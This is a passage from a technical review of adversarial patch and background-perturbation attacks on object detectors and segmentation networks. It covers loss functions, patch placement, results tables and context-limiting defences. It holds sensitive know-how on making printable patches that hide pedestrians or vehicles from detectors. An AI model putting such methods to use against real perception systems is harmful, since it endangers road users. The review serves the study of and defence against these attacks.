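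The pixel values may be part of the explanation. Lee and Kolter point out that Liu and colleagues never clipped the patch to the range of valid colours. On a scale from 0 to 1, no printer, screen or ordinary image file can reproduce a value of 30, but a convolutional layer will still multiply it by its weights and pass on a number far larger than any photograph would produce. Such large values could disrupt many networks, whichever one the attacker trained on. Nobody has tested this explanation in the DPatch experiments, but it is a reason not to treat the near-zero scores as evidence about printable patches.

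### Faint changes confined to the background

Li and colleagues attacked detectors with background changes too faint to notice. Their white-box method computes a new perturbation for every image and clips the result to valid pixel values. It targets what they call the single shot module, which is the whole network in a one-stage detector such as YOLO but only the proposal stage in Faster R-CNN.

The attack minimises the sum of three losses. The first aims to spoil the labels of correct boxes. A box counts as correct if it has an IoU above 0.5 with a real object and a score above 0.1 for the right category. For every such box, the attack raises the score $s_j^{\hat{c}}$ of the strongest wrong category:

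$$L_{tpc} = -\sum_{j} z_j \log s_j^{\hat{c}}$$

where $z_j$ is 1 for correct boxes and 0 for all others. In the proposal stage of Faster R-CNN the only wrong category is "background", so this loss pushes the network to discard proposals that contain objects.

The second loss moves the outlines. If $d_j$ is the sum of squared differences between the predicted and true offsets of box $j$ from its reference box, the loss is

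$$L_{shape} = \exp\left(-\sum_{j} z_j\, d_j\right)$$

and it shrinks as the predicted outlines drift away from the true ones. A detector can then label a bear correctly and still fail the IoU requirement.

The third loss creates objects that do not exist. It applies to boxes that touch no real object and have an IoU above 0.1 with one of the perturbed patches, and it raises the score of their strongest object category:

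$$L_{fpc} = -\sum_{j} r_j \log s_j^{c'}$$

where $r_j$ is 1 for those boxes and 0 for all others.

Li and colleagues cluster nearby objects into groups and give each group three patches. An initial patch is 0.2 times the size of the object and has one of five aspect ratios. The algorithm slides candidate patches across the image and picks those where the gradient of the total loss is strongest. The chosen patches must not overlap one another, and their distance from the objects must be at least 0.2 times the longer side of the largest object.

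Each patch then grows at every iteration by 2% of the image's shorter side, in whichever direction adds the most gradient, and never shrinks. Li and colleagues state the rule about the gap only for the initial patches, so the final ones may lie closer to the objects. The attack stops after 250 iterations, or earlier if no correct boxes remain or the distortion inside the patches becomes too large. The distortion limit is a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of image quality) of 35 decibels for two-stage detectors and 30 for one-stage detectors, which correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 4.5 and 8 brightness levels out of 255.

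### Results on thirteen detectors

Li and colleagues used 2,000 images from COCO to test five versions of Faster R-CNN and eight one-stage detectors: YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions each of SSD, RFB and FSSD. The table shows mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. MobileNet is a small feature network for devices with little computing power. The ResNet-50 versions of SSD, RFB and FSSD, which are not in the table, had an mAP between 26.1 and 28.8 under the full attack.

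| Detector | No attack | Random noise | First two losses | Third loss only | All three losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG | 62.4 | 62.5 | 48.1 | 50.7 | 41.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, MobileNet | 46.1 | 46.4 | 32.3 | 36.0 | 26.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 47.3 | 52.2 | 39.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 66.0 | 65.8 | 40.4 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 37.2 | 56.0 | 36.8 |
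| SSD, VGG | 48.3 | 47.8 | 36.3 | 26.2 | 24.5 |
| RFB, VGG | 48.3 | 46.5 | 32.3 | 30.2 | 26.0 |
| FSSD, VGG | 54.0 | 53.9 | 38.0 | 35.4 | 33.5 |
| YOLOv2, MobileNet | 46.6 | 45.4 | 35.3 | 23.6 | 22.3 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 49.0 | 49.6 | 39.5 | 32.7 | 33.3 |

Random noise of the same strength in the patches did almost nothing. The full attack cut mAP by about 42% on average for both kinds of detector.

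The third loss rewards false boxes that overlap the patches, so it can lower mAP without hiding any objects. In the one-stage detectors, this loss alone caused most of the drop in mAP. YOLOv2 fell from 46.6 to 23.6 mAP with the third loss, and only slightly lower, to 22.3, with all three. The results for the first two losses are therefore better evidence that background pixels affect the boxes of real objects. With those two losses, the one-stage detectors in the table lost between 19% and 33% of their mAP, and Faster R-CNN lost 23% with VGG and 47% with ResNet-152.

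The first two losses sometimes interfered with each other. The outline loss alone reduced YOLOv2's score to 26.9, while combining it with the label loss reduced the score only to 35.3. Li and colleagues suspect that the combined attack uses up the permitted distortion sooner. Background changes can thus badly displace YOLOv2's outlines, although a displaced outline is less dangerous to a pedestrian than a missing one. Faster R-CNN was less sensitive to the outline loss because its second stage corrects the outlines again.

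In another test, Li and colleagues tried to make the eight one-stage detectors report people in empty background. The mAP fell by only about 8% on average, which they took as a sign that creating a chosen category is harder than creating any category. But mAP is a poor measure of success here, because false people directly harm only the "person" score, one of 80 in the average, and so could lower mAP by at most 1.25 points. The detectors lost between 1.9 and 7.9 points, so the patches must have disturbed other categories as well. The figures do not show how many false people appeared.

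The patches transferred poorly between detectors. Patches computed for Faster R-CNN with ResNet-152 lowered the score of the ResNet-101 version by 6.5 points, compared with 29.8 points for patches computed for that version itself. YOLOv3 patches lowered YOLOv2's score by 6.7 points. Transfer between one-stage and two-stage detectors never lowered the score by more than 2.1 points. Such weak transfer is expected of faint perturbations, given the results of Xie and colleagues, and it makes the near-perfect transfer of DPatch seem even stranger.

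### Distance and object size

Of the three groups, only Li and colleagues varied the distance in a digital test. They placed patches at increasing distances from the objects, measured in multiples of the object's longest side, and tested the first two losses on the five versions of Faster R-CNN. The attack weakened steadily as the distance grew. In one example with ResNet-152, the detector began to detect a person on the left of the image again as the patches moved from 0.2 to 0.6 object lengths away. The longest distance they tested was one object length, so the result is better evidence about patches near an object than about patches much farther away.

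Small objects suffered most. Li and colleagues sorted the objects into four groups by size and compared mAP before and after the attack.

| Faster R-CNN version | Smallest objects | Second group | Third group | Largest objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 19.5 → 4.4 | 29.2 → 6.1 | 35.5 → 17.4 | 64.1 → 60.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 20.1 → 2.7 | 29.6 → 6.2 | 39.5 → 14.2 | 70.4 → 64.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 20.0 → 4.6 | 30.8 → 7.7 | 41.7 → 11.1 | 72.0 → 43.2 |

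Li and colleagues explain this by context. A network's filters have a fixed size, so the receptive field around a small object takes in more background than the one around a large object. The placement rule works in the same direction, because the gap between patch and object grows with the object's size. In the VGG version, the proposal stage has a receptive field of 228 pixels, so it reaches 114 pixels from its centre. For an object 50 pixels wide, a patch at the minimum gap begins 35 pixels from the object's centre, well within that range. For an object 300 pixels wide, it begins 210 pixels away and cannot alter the proposal scores computed at the centre. This would explain the large objects that VGG still detected and the heavier losses of ResNet-152, a much deeper network. Li and colleagues did not test the gap and the object size separately, so their table does not show how much each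 contributes.

They also report that crowded objects need fewer patches, which they attribute to overlapping receptive fields. The number of patches per object fell from 3 where the objects were far apart to 1.22 where they were closest together. This is partly a result of the method, which by rule gives three patches to an object that forms a group of its own, while objects in a larger group share patches.

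### Maximising the loss on the real objects

Lee and Kolter went back to a visible universal patch and changed the loss. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), which reuses their attack on aerial images, describes it as an expansion of DPatch. The two attacks paste a patch in the same way, but they ask different things of the detector. DPatch lowers the loss on a false answer key. Lee and Kolter keep the true one and raise the loss on it:

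$$\arg\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\,t\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[J\left(h_\theta(A(\delta, x, t)),\, y\right)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $x$ a photograph, $y$ its true objects, $h_\theta$ the detector and $J$ its loss. The function $A$ applies a random transformation $t$ to the patch and then pastes it into the photograph. Each update takes a step of projected gradient descent and then clips the patch's pixels to valid colours.

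The attack was run against YOLOv3 on COCO images at 416 × 416 pixels. Training took 300,000 iterations, and the best of five random starts was kept.

The first comparison left out clipping, to match DPatch, and placed both patches, each 120 × 120 pixels, in the top-left corner. The second comparison clipped both patches and added random transformations. The patches could appear anywhere in the image, measured 80 to 120 pixels on a side, were rotated by up to 10 degrees, and had their brightness multiplied by a factor between 0.4 and 1.6.

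| Confidence threshold | No patch | DPatch, unclipped | Lee and Kolter, unclipped | DPatch, clipped | Lee and Kolter, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 9.21 | 0.25 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 7.23 | 0.10 | 34.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 4.88 | 0.05 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

When its pixels were restricted to valid values, DPatch lost most of its effect. At a threshold of 0.001 it cut mAP by 29%, compared with 75% for Lee and Kolter's patch, and Lee and Kolter remark that DPatch did only marginally better than a random image. Clipping is probably the main reason, but the patches were also moved and transformed in the second comparison, so the gap between 9.21 and 39.6 does not measure the effect of clipping alone.

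Lee and Kolter suspect that the weakness lies in the ground truth used to train DPatch, which lists the patch as the only object. A YOLO detector assigns each object to one grid cell, so the loss is already low once the detector recognises the patch. Detecting real pedestrians in other cells adds little to the loss, which penalises those cells' objectness but not their bounding boxes or class labels. Lee and Kolter often saw the detector report the clipped DPatch with high confidence and still detect all the other objects. Their own loss increases with every real object the detector misses, so the patch has to suppress detection of those objects to raise it.

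The paper summarises its result as a fall from 55.4 to single-digit mAP, but these figures come from different thresholds. At a threshold of 0.001, the clipped patch reduced mAP from 55.4 to 13.8. Its only single-digit score on the full validation set was 7.2, at a threshold of 0.5, where the detector scored 40.9 without a patch. Compared at the same threshold, the reductions are still large, at 75% for the lowest threshold and 82% for the highest.

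It is harder to say how much of this effect occurred at a distance. A patch of 120 × 120 pixels covers about 8% of the image, and at a random position it will sometimes hide part or all of an object. Lee and Kolter did not score covered and uncovered objects separately. The clipped DPatch is a rough control, because it had the same range of sizes and positions and must have covered objects about as often. It lowered the detector's score by 15.8 points at the lowest threshold, while Lee and Kolter's patch lowered it by 41.6. Covering objects therefore cannot by itself explain the 25.8-point difference. However, an adversarial pattern that overlaps part of an object may do more harm than a plain one, so some of the difference could come from overlap.

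False boxes at the patch may also have lowered the scores. Lee and Kolter found that their patch attracted most of the detector's candidate boxes and had developed zebra stripes. Zebra also had the lowest score of any category, 1.27, under the clipped patch at the lowest threshold. This is consistent with the detector reporting zebras at the patch, an effect that Saha and colleagues later excluded from their scores.

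The patch in the corner test mostly avoided covering objects, but its pixels were invalid. The random-position test used valid pixels, so the patch could be printed and placed in front of a webcam, but it could land on an object. Li and colleagues also used valid pixels and started from the background, but their changes were faint and specific to one image. None of these experiments combined a visible patch, valid pixels and a position that leaves the scored objects uncovered, all of which are needed to test how a poster on a wall could affect the detection of a pedestrian across the street.

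| Design | Location | Visibility | Valid pixels | Overlap with objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, DPatch | Top-left corner, with one test at random positions | Visible, 20 to 80 pixels wide | No | Only objects that reach the corner, but any object in the random test |
| Li and colleagues | Background, at first at least 0.2 of the largest box side away | Faint | Yes | None at first, but the patches then grow with no stated gap |
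| Lee and Kolter, unclipped | Top-left corner | Visible, 120 pixels wide | No | Only objects that reach the corner |
| Lee and Kolter, clipped | Random | Visible, 80 to 120 pixels wide | Yes | Possible, with no separate score |

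## Patches that make YOLO miss one category

Saha and colleagues designed the first patch in this report that is visible, printable and certain to leave the scored objects uncovered. They pasted a small square into the top-left corner of photographs and computed its pixels so that YOLOv2 would stop reporting one chosen category, such as birds, elsewhere in the image. They call this a blindness attack. They first posted the paper in September 2019, revised it in April 2020 and published it that year at a workshop of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

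Most elements of Saha and colleagues' attack had appeared in earlier work. Brown and colleagues had introduced universal patches for classifiers, and DPatch had already used a patch in the corner of an image, though with invalid pixel values. Lee and Kolter's patch suppressed detections of every category, and another group had fooled a detector with signboards directly below stop signs. Saha and colleagues added a single target category, a set of images in which the patch never touches an object of that category, and a score that ignores false boxes at the patch. They also retrained the detector to rely less on an object's surroundings and checked whether this weakened the attack. A thesis from their university, *Universal Adversarial Patches*, similarly uses patches that exploit "latent contextual information" against both classifiers and detectors.

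### Lowering the probability of one category

The blindness attack lowers a box's score only through the category probability, and its loss omits objectness. Saha and colleagues wanted to remove correct detections rather than add false ones because they consider missing one pedestrian more dangerous to a self-driving car's surroundings than detecting many who aren't there.

Let $G_c$ be the set of positions in YOLOv2's output grid that match true objects of category $c$, and let $p_g(c)$ be the probability that the network gives $c$ at position $g$. With $x$, $m$ and $z$ standing for the photograph, the mask and the patch as before, the attack looks for

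$$\max_{z}\ \sum_{g \in G_c} -\log p_g\left(c \mid x \odot (1-m) + z \odot m\right)$$

Each term is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classification. It is 0.22 when the network gives the correct category a probability of 0.8, and 2.3 when that probability drops to 0.1.

The patch starts as a black square. At each iteration the attack computes the gradient, updates the pixels with Adam (an optimisation method that adapts the step size for each variable) and clips them to the range of valid colours. The attack stops after 250 iterations, or earlier if the detector no longer reports any object of the category. Saha and colleagues also tried standard PGD, which did no better.

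This procedure produces a separate patch for each photograph. To make a universal patch, the attack carries the same square from one training image to the next, updates it ten times on each, and goes through the training images 100 times. The test images are not among the training images.

When a photograph contains several objects of the category, summing their losses directs much of the attack at objects that it has already suppressed. The gradient with respect to the network's raw score for the correct category has size $1 - p$, so an object that the network still recognises with a probability of 0.95 has a weight of 0.05, while one that has already fallen to 0.1 has a weight of 0.9. Xie and colleagues avoided this by dropping a target as soon as the network misclassified it. This difference may explain some partial failures, such as a photograph in the supplement by Saha and colleagues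 in which the detector still found three of seven cars, but they did not investigate the cause.

### Scoring missed objects separately from false boxes

Confident false boxes at a patch can lower average precision (AP) on top of any loss from missed objects. Suppose a test set contains three trains. Under attack, the detector misses one, finds the other two with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and reports a false train at the patch with a confidence of 0.95. Precision is 1/2 at the first correct box and 2/3 at the second, so AP is 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44. Deleting the false box raises AP to 0.67, and the remaining loss comes entirely from the missed train. Saha and colleagues deleted false detections at the patch before computing any score.

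For each of the 20 PASCAL VOC categories, they also kept only the photographs that contain the category and in which no object of that category overlaps the patch. The patch measures 100 × 100 pixels in a 416 × 416 image, or 5.8% of the area, and begins five pixels from the top and left edges. The filter left 454 of 545 images for chairs but only 160 of 332 for cats, probably because a cat often fills much of the frame. It therefore tends to remove large objects. Li and colleagues had found that changes in the background harm the detection of small objects most, so the effect might be somewhat weaker on uncovered objects with a more typical range of sizes.

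The filter ensures that the patch doesn't overlap objects of the category under attack, but not that it is far from them. A bird may begin one pixel from the patch's edge or sit in the opposite corner, and the scores combine both cases. The patch may also cover objects of other categories, because the filter doesn't apply to them.

The mean scores are also not directly comparable with the mAP figures for earlier patches. Saha and colleagues ran a separate attack for each category, recorded the AP of that category alone, and averaged the 20 results. For example, their universal aeroplane patch reduced the AP for aeroplanes by 49.6 points. If it left the other 19 categories unchanged, the detector's ordinary mAP would fall by only 2.5 points. DPatch and Lee and Kolter's patch each had to lower the scores of all categories at once, and false boxes at the patch helped them do so. The datasets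 and versions of YOLO also differed, so a fall of 20 points in the mean for the blindness attack is neither weaker nor stronger evidence than a fall of 40 points in mAP for Lee and Kolter's patch.

Even the stricter score depends on more than the number of missed objects. False boxes away from the patch still lower it, and so does a correct box that ranks below false ones. But because the confidence threshold is only 0.005, a bird whose box drops from 0.7 to 0.01 confidence may still count as found.

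### How much each category lost

The patches computed for single photographs reduced the mean score from 76.04 to 55.42, and the universal patches reduced it from 76.85 to 56.24. The starting scores differ because the two tests use different sets of images. The table gives scores for nine of the 20 categories and the mean over all 20.

| Category | One patch per image | Universal patch |
|---|---|---|
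| Aeroplane | 75.05 → 40.89 | 79.25 → 29.66 |
| Train | 83.30 → 47.96 | 87.59 → 42.07 |
| Bird | 75.22 → 44.11 | 77.19 → 39.70 |
| Cat | 80.96 → 57.25 | 80.59 → 44.41 |
| Cow | 85.19 → 54.03 | 85.76 → 61.94 |
| Car | 79.86 → 62.28 | 79.47 → 60.26 |
| Person | 75.62 → 59.87 | 75.41 → 65.20 |
| Bottle | 50.59 → 39.90 | 49.70 → 44.67 |
| Dining table | 76.32 → 71.27 | 77.39 → 77.12 |
| Mean of all 20 | 76.04 → 55.42 | 76.85 → 56.24 |

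The universal patch for aeroplanes cut that category's score by well over half, while the one for dining tables had almost no effect. Aeroplanes, trains, birds and boats were among the most vulnerable categories, and all tend to appear in typical surroundings such as sky, rails or water. Sofas, chairs, bottles and tables, which appear in more varied indoor scenes, lost much less. This would fit an attack that works through context, although cats appear almost anywhere and still lost 36 points. Size does not explain the pattern either, since bottles are small and trains are large.

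The universal patch reduced the score for people by about 10 points, half the average loss across categories. The smaller loss matters for an attack in which a billboard hides pedestrians from a car. PASCAL VOC consists of general photographs, so Saha and colleagues also tested universal patches for pedestrians and cars on KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a moving car.

On average, a universal patch did as much damage as a patch fitted to one photograph, which is surprising because an attacker who knows the exact image should have the advantage. The likely reason is that a universal patch received 1,000 updates for every image in its training set, whereas a patch for one image received at most 250. With more updates, a single-image patch could probably lower the score below 55.42.

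The universal patches were much more sensitive to size, as tests in the supplement show.

| Patch size in pixels | Share of the image | Mean score, one patch per image | Mean score, universal patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0% | 76.04 | 76.85 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.4% | 73.77 | 76.47 |
| 75 × 75 | 3.3% | 66.79 | 72.25 |
| 100 × 100 | 5.8% | 55.42 | 56.24 |

A universal patch of 50 × 50 pixels lowered the detector's score by less than half a point. To have the full effect, a square poster would have to fill about a quarter of the width of the camera's picture, and a billboard across the street would often appear smaller than that. The DPatch results look stranger in comparison, because a DPatch of 20 × 20 pixels removed nearly all of Faster R-CNN's mAP, while the 50 × 50 patch, with six times the area and valid colours, hardly affects YOLOv2. The detectors, losses and scores differ, but the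 comparison adds to the suspicion that DPatch owed much of its strength to impossible pixel values.

Saha and colleagues ran three controls to check whether any object in the corner would have the same effect. A plain white square gave a mean score of 76.33, a square of random noise gave 76.20, and an out-of-context patch, which shows something foreign to the scene, gave 75.93. All three are within 0.3 points of the score without a patch. The largest drop in any category was 1.6 points, for boats with the out-of-context patch.

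The loss of 20 points depends on the particular pattern that the attack computes. The white square covers the same part of the scene as the adversarial patch, and removing or replacing the real context in that corner made almost no difference to the detector. The detector therefore does not miss birds merely because it can no longer see the top-left corner, and it does not react strongly to an odd texture or an unexpected thing in view. This also limits what "context" can mean here. Whether sensitivity to a computed pattern is still a form of contextual reasoning is a separate question.

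### Whether the object disappears or gets another label

The loss for the "blindness attack" does not require the object to vanish from the detector's output, despite the attack's name. YOLOv2's category probabilities add up to 1, so when the attack lowers one of them, the sum of the others must rise.

Suppose a box around a cat has an objectness of 0.9 and a cat probability of 0.8, which gives a score of 0.72. The attack lowers the cat probability to 0.1 and leaves objectness unchanged. If the network raises the dog probability to 0.8, the detector reports a dog with the same score of 0.72. If the network instead spreads the remaining 0.9 evenly over the other 19 categories, each receives about 0.05, and the highest score in the box is still the cat's, at 0.09. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would then report nothing.

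Mislabeling a cat and missing it entirely lower the AP for cats by the same amount. On a road, the two errors may have very different consequences, because a car can still brake for a pedestrian it mistakes for a cyclist, but not for one it doesn't detect. The main results show that the detector no longer finds the object under its correct label, but not how often it gives the object another label.

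Saha and colleagues also attacked objectness instead of the category probability. Lowering objectness suppresses a box under all labels. This attack reduced the mean score from 76.04 to 58.49, a drop about 85% as large as the original attack's. A patch in the corner can thus make detections disappear entirely, but the attacker can no longer choose which category to suppress.

Which loss worked better depended on the category. Attacking objectness left cats at 71.91 and dogs at 71.94, compared with 57.25 and 62.90 for the original attack. It was slightly stronger than the original attack for people (58.30 compared with 59.87), cars, boats and aeroplanes. This may be because the network can easily exchange "cat" for "dog", so an attack on the category probability needs to make only a small change, whereas no other PASCAL VOC category resembles a person. Cows and sheep don't fit this explanation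 well, since they also resemble each other but lost only about 3 points more under the original attack.

In the second experiment, Saha and colleagues tried to make the detector label every object in a photograph as one target category, such as sheep. For scoring, they replaced the true labels with the target label, so a detection counted as correct only if it put the target label on a real object's box. The mean score was 0.0 without a patch and 18.61 with a patch computed for each image. "Person" was the easiest target, at 28.64, and "bottle" the hardest, at 11.99.

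The detector therefore gave the chosen wrong label to a fair number of objects that the patch did not touch, but far from all. In one example, it still recognised a horse correctly. Saha and colleagues note that this task is harder than the blindness attack, which succeeds if the detector gives an object any wrong label or misses it. The score is not the percentage of relabelled objects, because AP also depends on how the boxes are ranked. It does show that a patch can cause relabelling from a distance when the attacker aims for it. The blindness attack does not aim for relabelling, and it seems most likely to produce a mixture of missing and relabelled objects.

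### The claim that other categories are spared

Saha and colleagues write in their introduction that the patch blinds the detector to one category without influencing the detection of others. In their discussion of earlier work, they make the more cautious claim that it does "not strongly influence" the others. This selectivity is the main difference from Lee and Kolter's patch, so it matters whether the evidence supports it.

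The numerical results do not show whether a patch that hides one category leaves the others detectable. The tables for the blindness attack, in both the paper and the supplement, give the score for the category under attack but not, for example, the AP for dogs, people or cars while a patch is suppressing cats. Pictures of individual scenes can show that selective failures occur, but not how common they are.

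A patch trained to hide one category probably affects others to some extent, because the loss contains no term that rewards detecting them correctly. The outputs for all categories also depend on the same feature layers, so a pattern strong enough to change the features around a cat may change them around a nearby sofa. Metzen and colleagues did measure selectivity for a whole-image perturbation that removed pedestrians, and found that 14% of the other pixels also changed their label.

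Relabelling would create another problem for the claim. If a patch against cats makes the detector report half of them as dogs, these false detections lower precision, so the AP for dogs falls even if every real dog is still detected. The attack can leave the other categories' scores unchanged only if the detector misses the cats entirely or gives their new labels very low confidence.

Testing whether each patch affects only its target category would take little extra work. For each of the 20 universal patches, a researcher would compute the AP of all 20 categories with and without the patch, which gives a table of 400 differences. Large losses for the target categories and small ones elsewhere would confirm that the attacks are selective. The table would also show which categories the relabelled objects are assigned to. For example, if a patch against cats lowers the AP for dogs but not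 the recall of real dogs, it must be causing false dog detections.

### Retraining the detector to rely less on context

If the patch works because YOLOv2 uses information from outside an object's box, a detector that uses less of that information should be harder to fool. Saha and colleagues tested this by changing the detector in three ways.

The first, which they call Grad-Defense, adds a penalty during training. Let $y^c$ be the confidence that a box $B$ contains an object of category $c$, and let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value in channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ of an intermediate feature map. The influence of each position is the sum of the absolute derivatives over all channels, divided by the total for the whole map:

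$$\beta_{ij} = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|, \qquad \hat{\beta}_{ij} = \frac{\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}}$$

The extra loss is the share of the influence that lies inside the box, with a minus sign:

$$L = -\sum_{(i,j) \in B} \hat{\beta}_{ij}$$

If 60% of the influence on a detected bird comes from inside its box, the loss is −0.6. Training lowers the loss towards −1, where no position outside the box has any influence. The limit adapts to the size of each object, and because the loss uses the detector's own boxes, it can also be applied to unlabelled photographs. Saha and colleagues took the idea from Grad-CAM, which uses such derivatives to highlight the parts of an image behind a network's decision. They found the original method unsuitable for detectors and adapted it to explain one box at a time.

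The second change was to the training images. Saha and colleagues cut an object out of one photograph, pasted it at the same position in another and blurred its edges. They removed the labels of any objects that the pasted one covered and kept the other labels. The resulting images show cows in living rooms and sofas on runways, so the surroundings become a less reliable guide to an object's category.

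The third change restricts the receptive field directly by replacing all filters in the layers after the sixteenth with 1 × 1 filters, which combine the channels at one position but take in nothing from its neighbours. In the standard YOLOv2 design, this leaves each output with a receptive field of about 180 pixels, so the corner patch cannot affect any output centred more than about 200 pixels from the left or the top edge of the image.

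The table gives the mean scores of the resulting detectors with and without universal patches.

| Detector | Without patch | With patch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard YOLOv2 | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.61 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.25 |
| Trained on out-of-context objects | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.32 |
| Late filters reduced to 1 × 1 | 59.55 | 59.57 | None |

With the small filters, the attack stopped working completely. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the patch acts through the wide receptive fields of the late layers. Small filters are nearly useless as a defence, because they lower the detector's score by 17 points on ordinary images and raise it by only 3 points under attack. Saha and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the network's reduced capacity and to large objects no longer fitting into the receptive field. The drop therefore does not measure how much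 the original detector gained from context.

Training on out-of-context objects reduced the patch's effect by about three quarters, but it again greatly lowered detection accuracy. Some of that drop may come from losing useful context, and some from the unnatural look of the pasted objects, which never appear in the test photographs.

Grad-Defense lowered the score on ordinary images by less than one point and nearly halved the damage from universal patches. It helped less against patches computed for each image, which lowered the score from 75.83 to 61.31, a loss of 14.5 points compared with 20.6 for the standard detector. Saha and colleagues computed these patches against the defended network itself, so the improvement does not depend on the attacker being unaware of the defence.

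One reason the patches still worked at all may be that the penalty applies to a feature map deep in the network, where every position already summarises a wide area of the image. A patch outside the box can therefore alter the features inside it without violating the constraint. The penalty also concerns derivatives, which describe the effect of very small changes, whereas a patch replaces its pixels entirely.

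The improvement may overstate how well Grad-Defense works. The attack follows gradients from the detector's output back to the patch, and Grad-Defense trains the network to make some of those gradients small, so the attack may miss a harmful pattern that still exists. Testing the defended detector with patches computed on the standard one, or with patches found without using gradients, would help show whether patches have less influence or are only harder to find.

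Saha and colleagues report that Grad-Defense performed better than every other defence they compared, including adversarial training. They had considered adversarial training a poor match for this attack because computing a patch takes up to 250 iterations per image, and a training set contains thousands of images. They also considered detecting the patch itself, and blurring, though an attacker could overcome blurring by retraining the patch.

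## Perturbing one region of a scene to mislabel another

Saha and colleagues kept their patch off the objects under attack, but they did not control its distance from those objects or measure its effect on other categories. Both are easier to do in segmentation, where an attacker can specify exactly which pixels to change and which labels to alter, and a researcher can measure the results pixel by pixel.

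### Two masks that do not overlap

Nakka and Salzmann define their attack with two masks the size of the image. The perturbation mask $M$ is 1 wherever the attacker may change pixels, and the fooling mask $F$ is 1 wherever the attacker wants a new label. In what they call an indirect attack, no pixel has the value 1 in both masks. The attack looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{j:\,F_j=1} J\left(y^{t}_j,\ f(X+M\odot\delta)_j\right) + \sum_{j:\,F_j=0} J\left(y^{pred}_j,\ f(X+M\odot\delta)_j\right)$$

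Here $X$ is the image, $f(\cdot)_j$ is the network's output at pixel $j$, and $J$ is the cross-entropy. The first sum is lower when the pixels in the fooling mask take on the attacker's labels $y^t$. The second is lower when all other pixels keep the labels $y^{pred}$ that the network gave them in the original image. The blindness attack had no term like the second sum.

In Cityscapes street scenes, Nakka and Salzmann perturbed only static regions such as road, buildings and sky, and targeted people and vehicles. Like Fischer and colleagues, they aimed to give each target pixel the label of the nearest background, so a car might be labeled as road. They ran projected gradient descent for at most 100 steps and stopped once 90% of the target pixels had the new label, so the highest possible score in their tests was roughly 90%.

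They compared five networks. The FCN has no special mechanism for gathering context. DRNet widens its receptive field by spacing out the inputs of its filters, and PSPNet pools features over large parts of the image. PSANet and DANet both link each position in the feature map to every other position. When the attack could use the whole static area and change each pixel by at most 2.5 brightness levels, it made PSPNet and PSANet assign the intended label to 85% of the target pixels, compared with 79% for DANet, 56% for DRNet and 29% for the FCN. More than 98% of the pixels outside the fooling mask kept their labels.

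These changes could lie right beside a car, however, so the figures say little about distant perturbations.

### How the effect falls with distance

In the next test, Nakka and Salzmann changed only static pixels at least a given distance from every person and vehicle. The images measured 1024 × 512 pixels, so 100 pixels is about a tenth of the width. The table shows the percentage of target pixels that took the intended label. The last row comes from the supplement to their preprint, which adds U-Net, an older network they trained themselves.

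| Network | mIoU without attack | No minimum distance | At least 50 pixels | At least 100 pixels | At least 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 66 | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRNet | 64 | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| DANet | 67 | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSPNet | 73 | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 |
| PSANet | 72 | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 |
| U-Net | 33.7 | 89 | 70 | 60 | 47 |

A gap of 50 pixels protected the FCN almost completely, so most of its vulnerability to off-object changes came from pixels very close to the target. In PSANet, nearly half of the target pixels still took the attacker's intended label when every changed pixel was at least 150 pixels away. That result is much stronger evidence for a distant effect than the digital tests on detectors, because the changed pixels neither overlapped the target nor lay close to it.

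In this test, the largest change to a pixel averaged between a quarter and a half of the full brightness range, depending on the network and the distance. That is large for perturbations that Nakka and Salzmann call imperceptible, though most pixels changed by much less.

A larger minimum distance also leaves the attacker fewer pixels to change, so the test mixes distance with area. Nakka and Salzmann ran a second version that limited the total size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. In PSANet, the total size stayed almost constant across the three distances, and the success rate still fell from 75% to 66% and then 44%. The decline is therefore not just a result of weaker perturbations, though the attacker still had fewer places to choose from. (For PSPNet in this version, the main paper gives 23% at 100 pixels and 0% at 150, while the supplement gives 56% and 20%.)

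Nakka and Salzmann also chose 150 test images that differ from typical street scenes, with vehicles covering at least 8% of the area, because small objects lie within the immediate receptive field of their surroundings. A distant pedestrian might therefore be easier to hide than these results suggest, at least with nearby changes.

### Finding a few sensitive regions

An attacker who wants to put up a sticker needs to know where to put it. Nakka and Salzmann divide the static area into $T$ blocks with masks $M_1, \dots, M_T$ and add two terms to the attack's loss, which they write as $J_t$:

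$$\lambda_2 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert M_t \odot \delta \rVert_2 + \lambda_1 \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + J_t$$

The first term, a group-sparsity term, concentrates the perturbation in a few blocks, and the second keeps the whole perturbation small. Suppose one perturbation has size 4 in a single block, and another has size 2 in each of four blocks. The squared sizes add up to 16 for each perturbation, so the second term is the same for both. The unsquared sizes add up to 4 for the first perturbation and 8 for the second, so the group-sparsity term favours the single block.

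After this optimisation, the attack keeps only the blocks with the largest changes and computes a new perturbation for them without the group-sparsity term. When the blocks made up 5% of the static area, PSANet gave 44% of the target pixels the intended label, compared with 21% for PSPNet and DANet, 4.5% for DRNet and 1% for the FCN. PSANet gave 70% of the target pixels a wrong label, whether or not it was the intended one.

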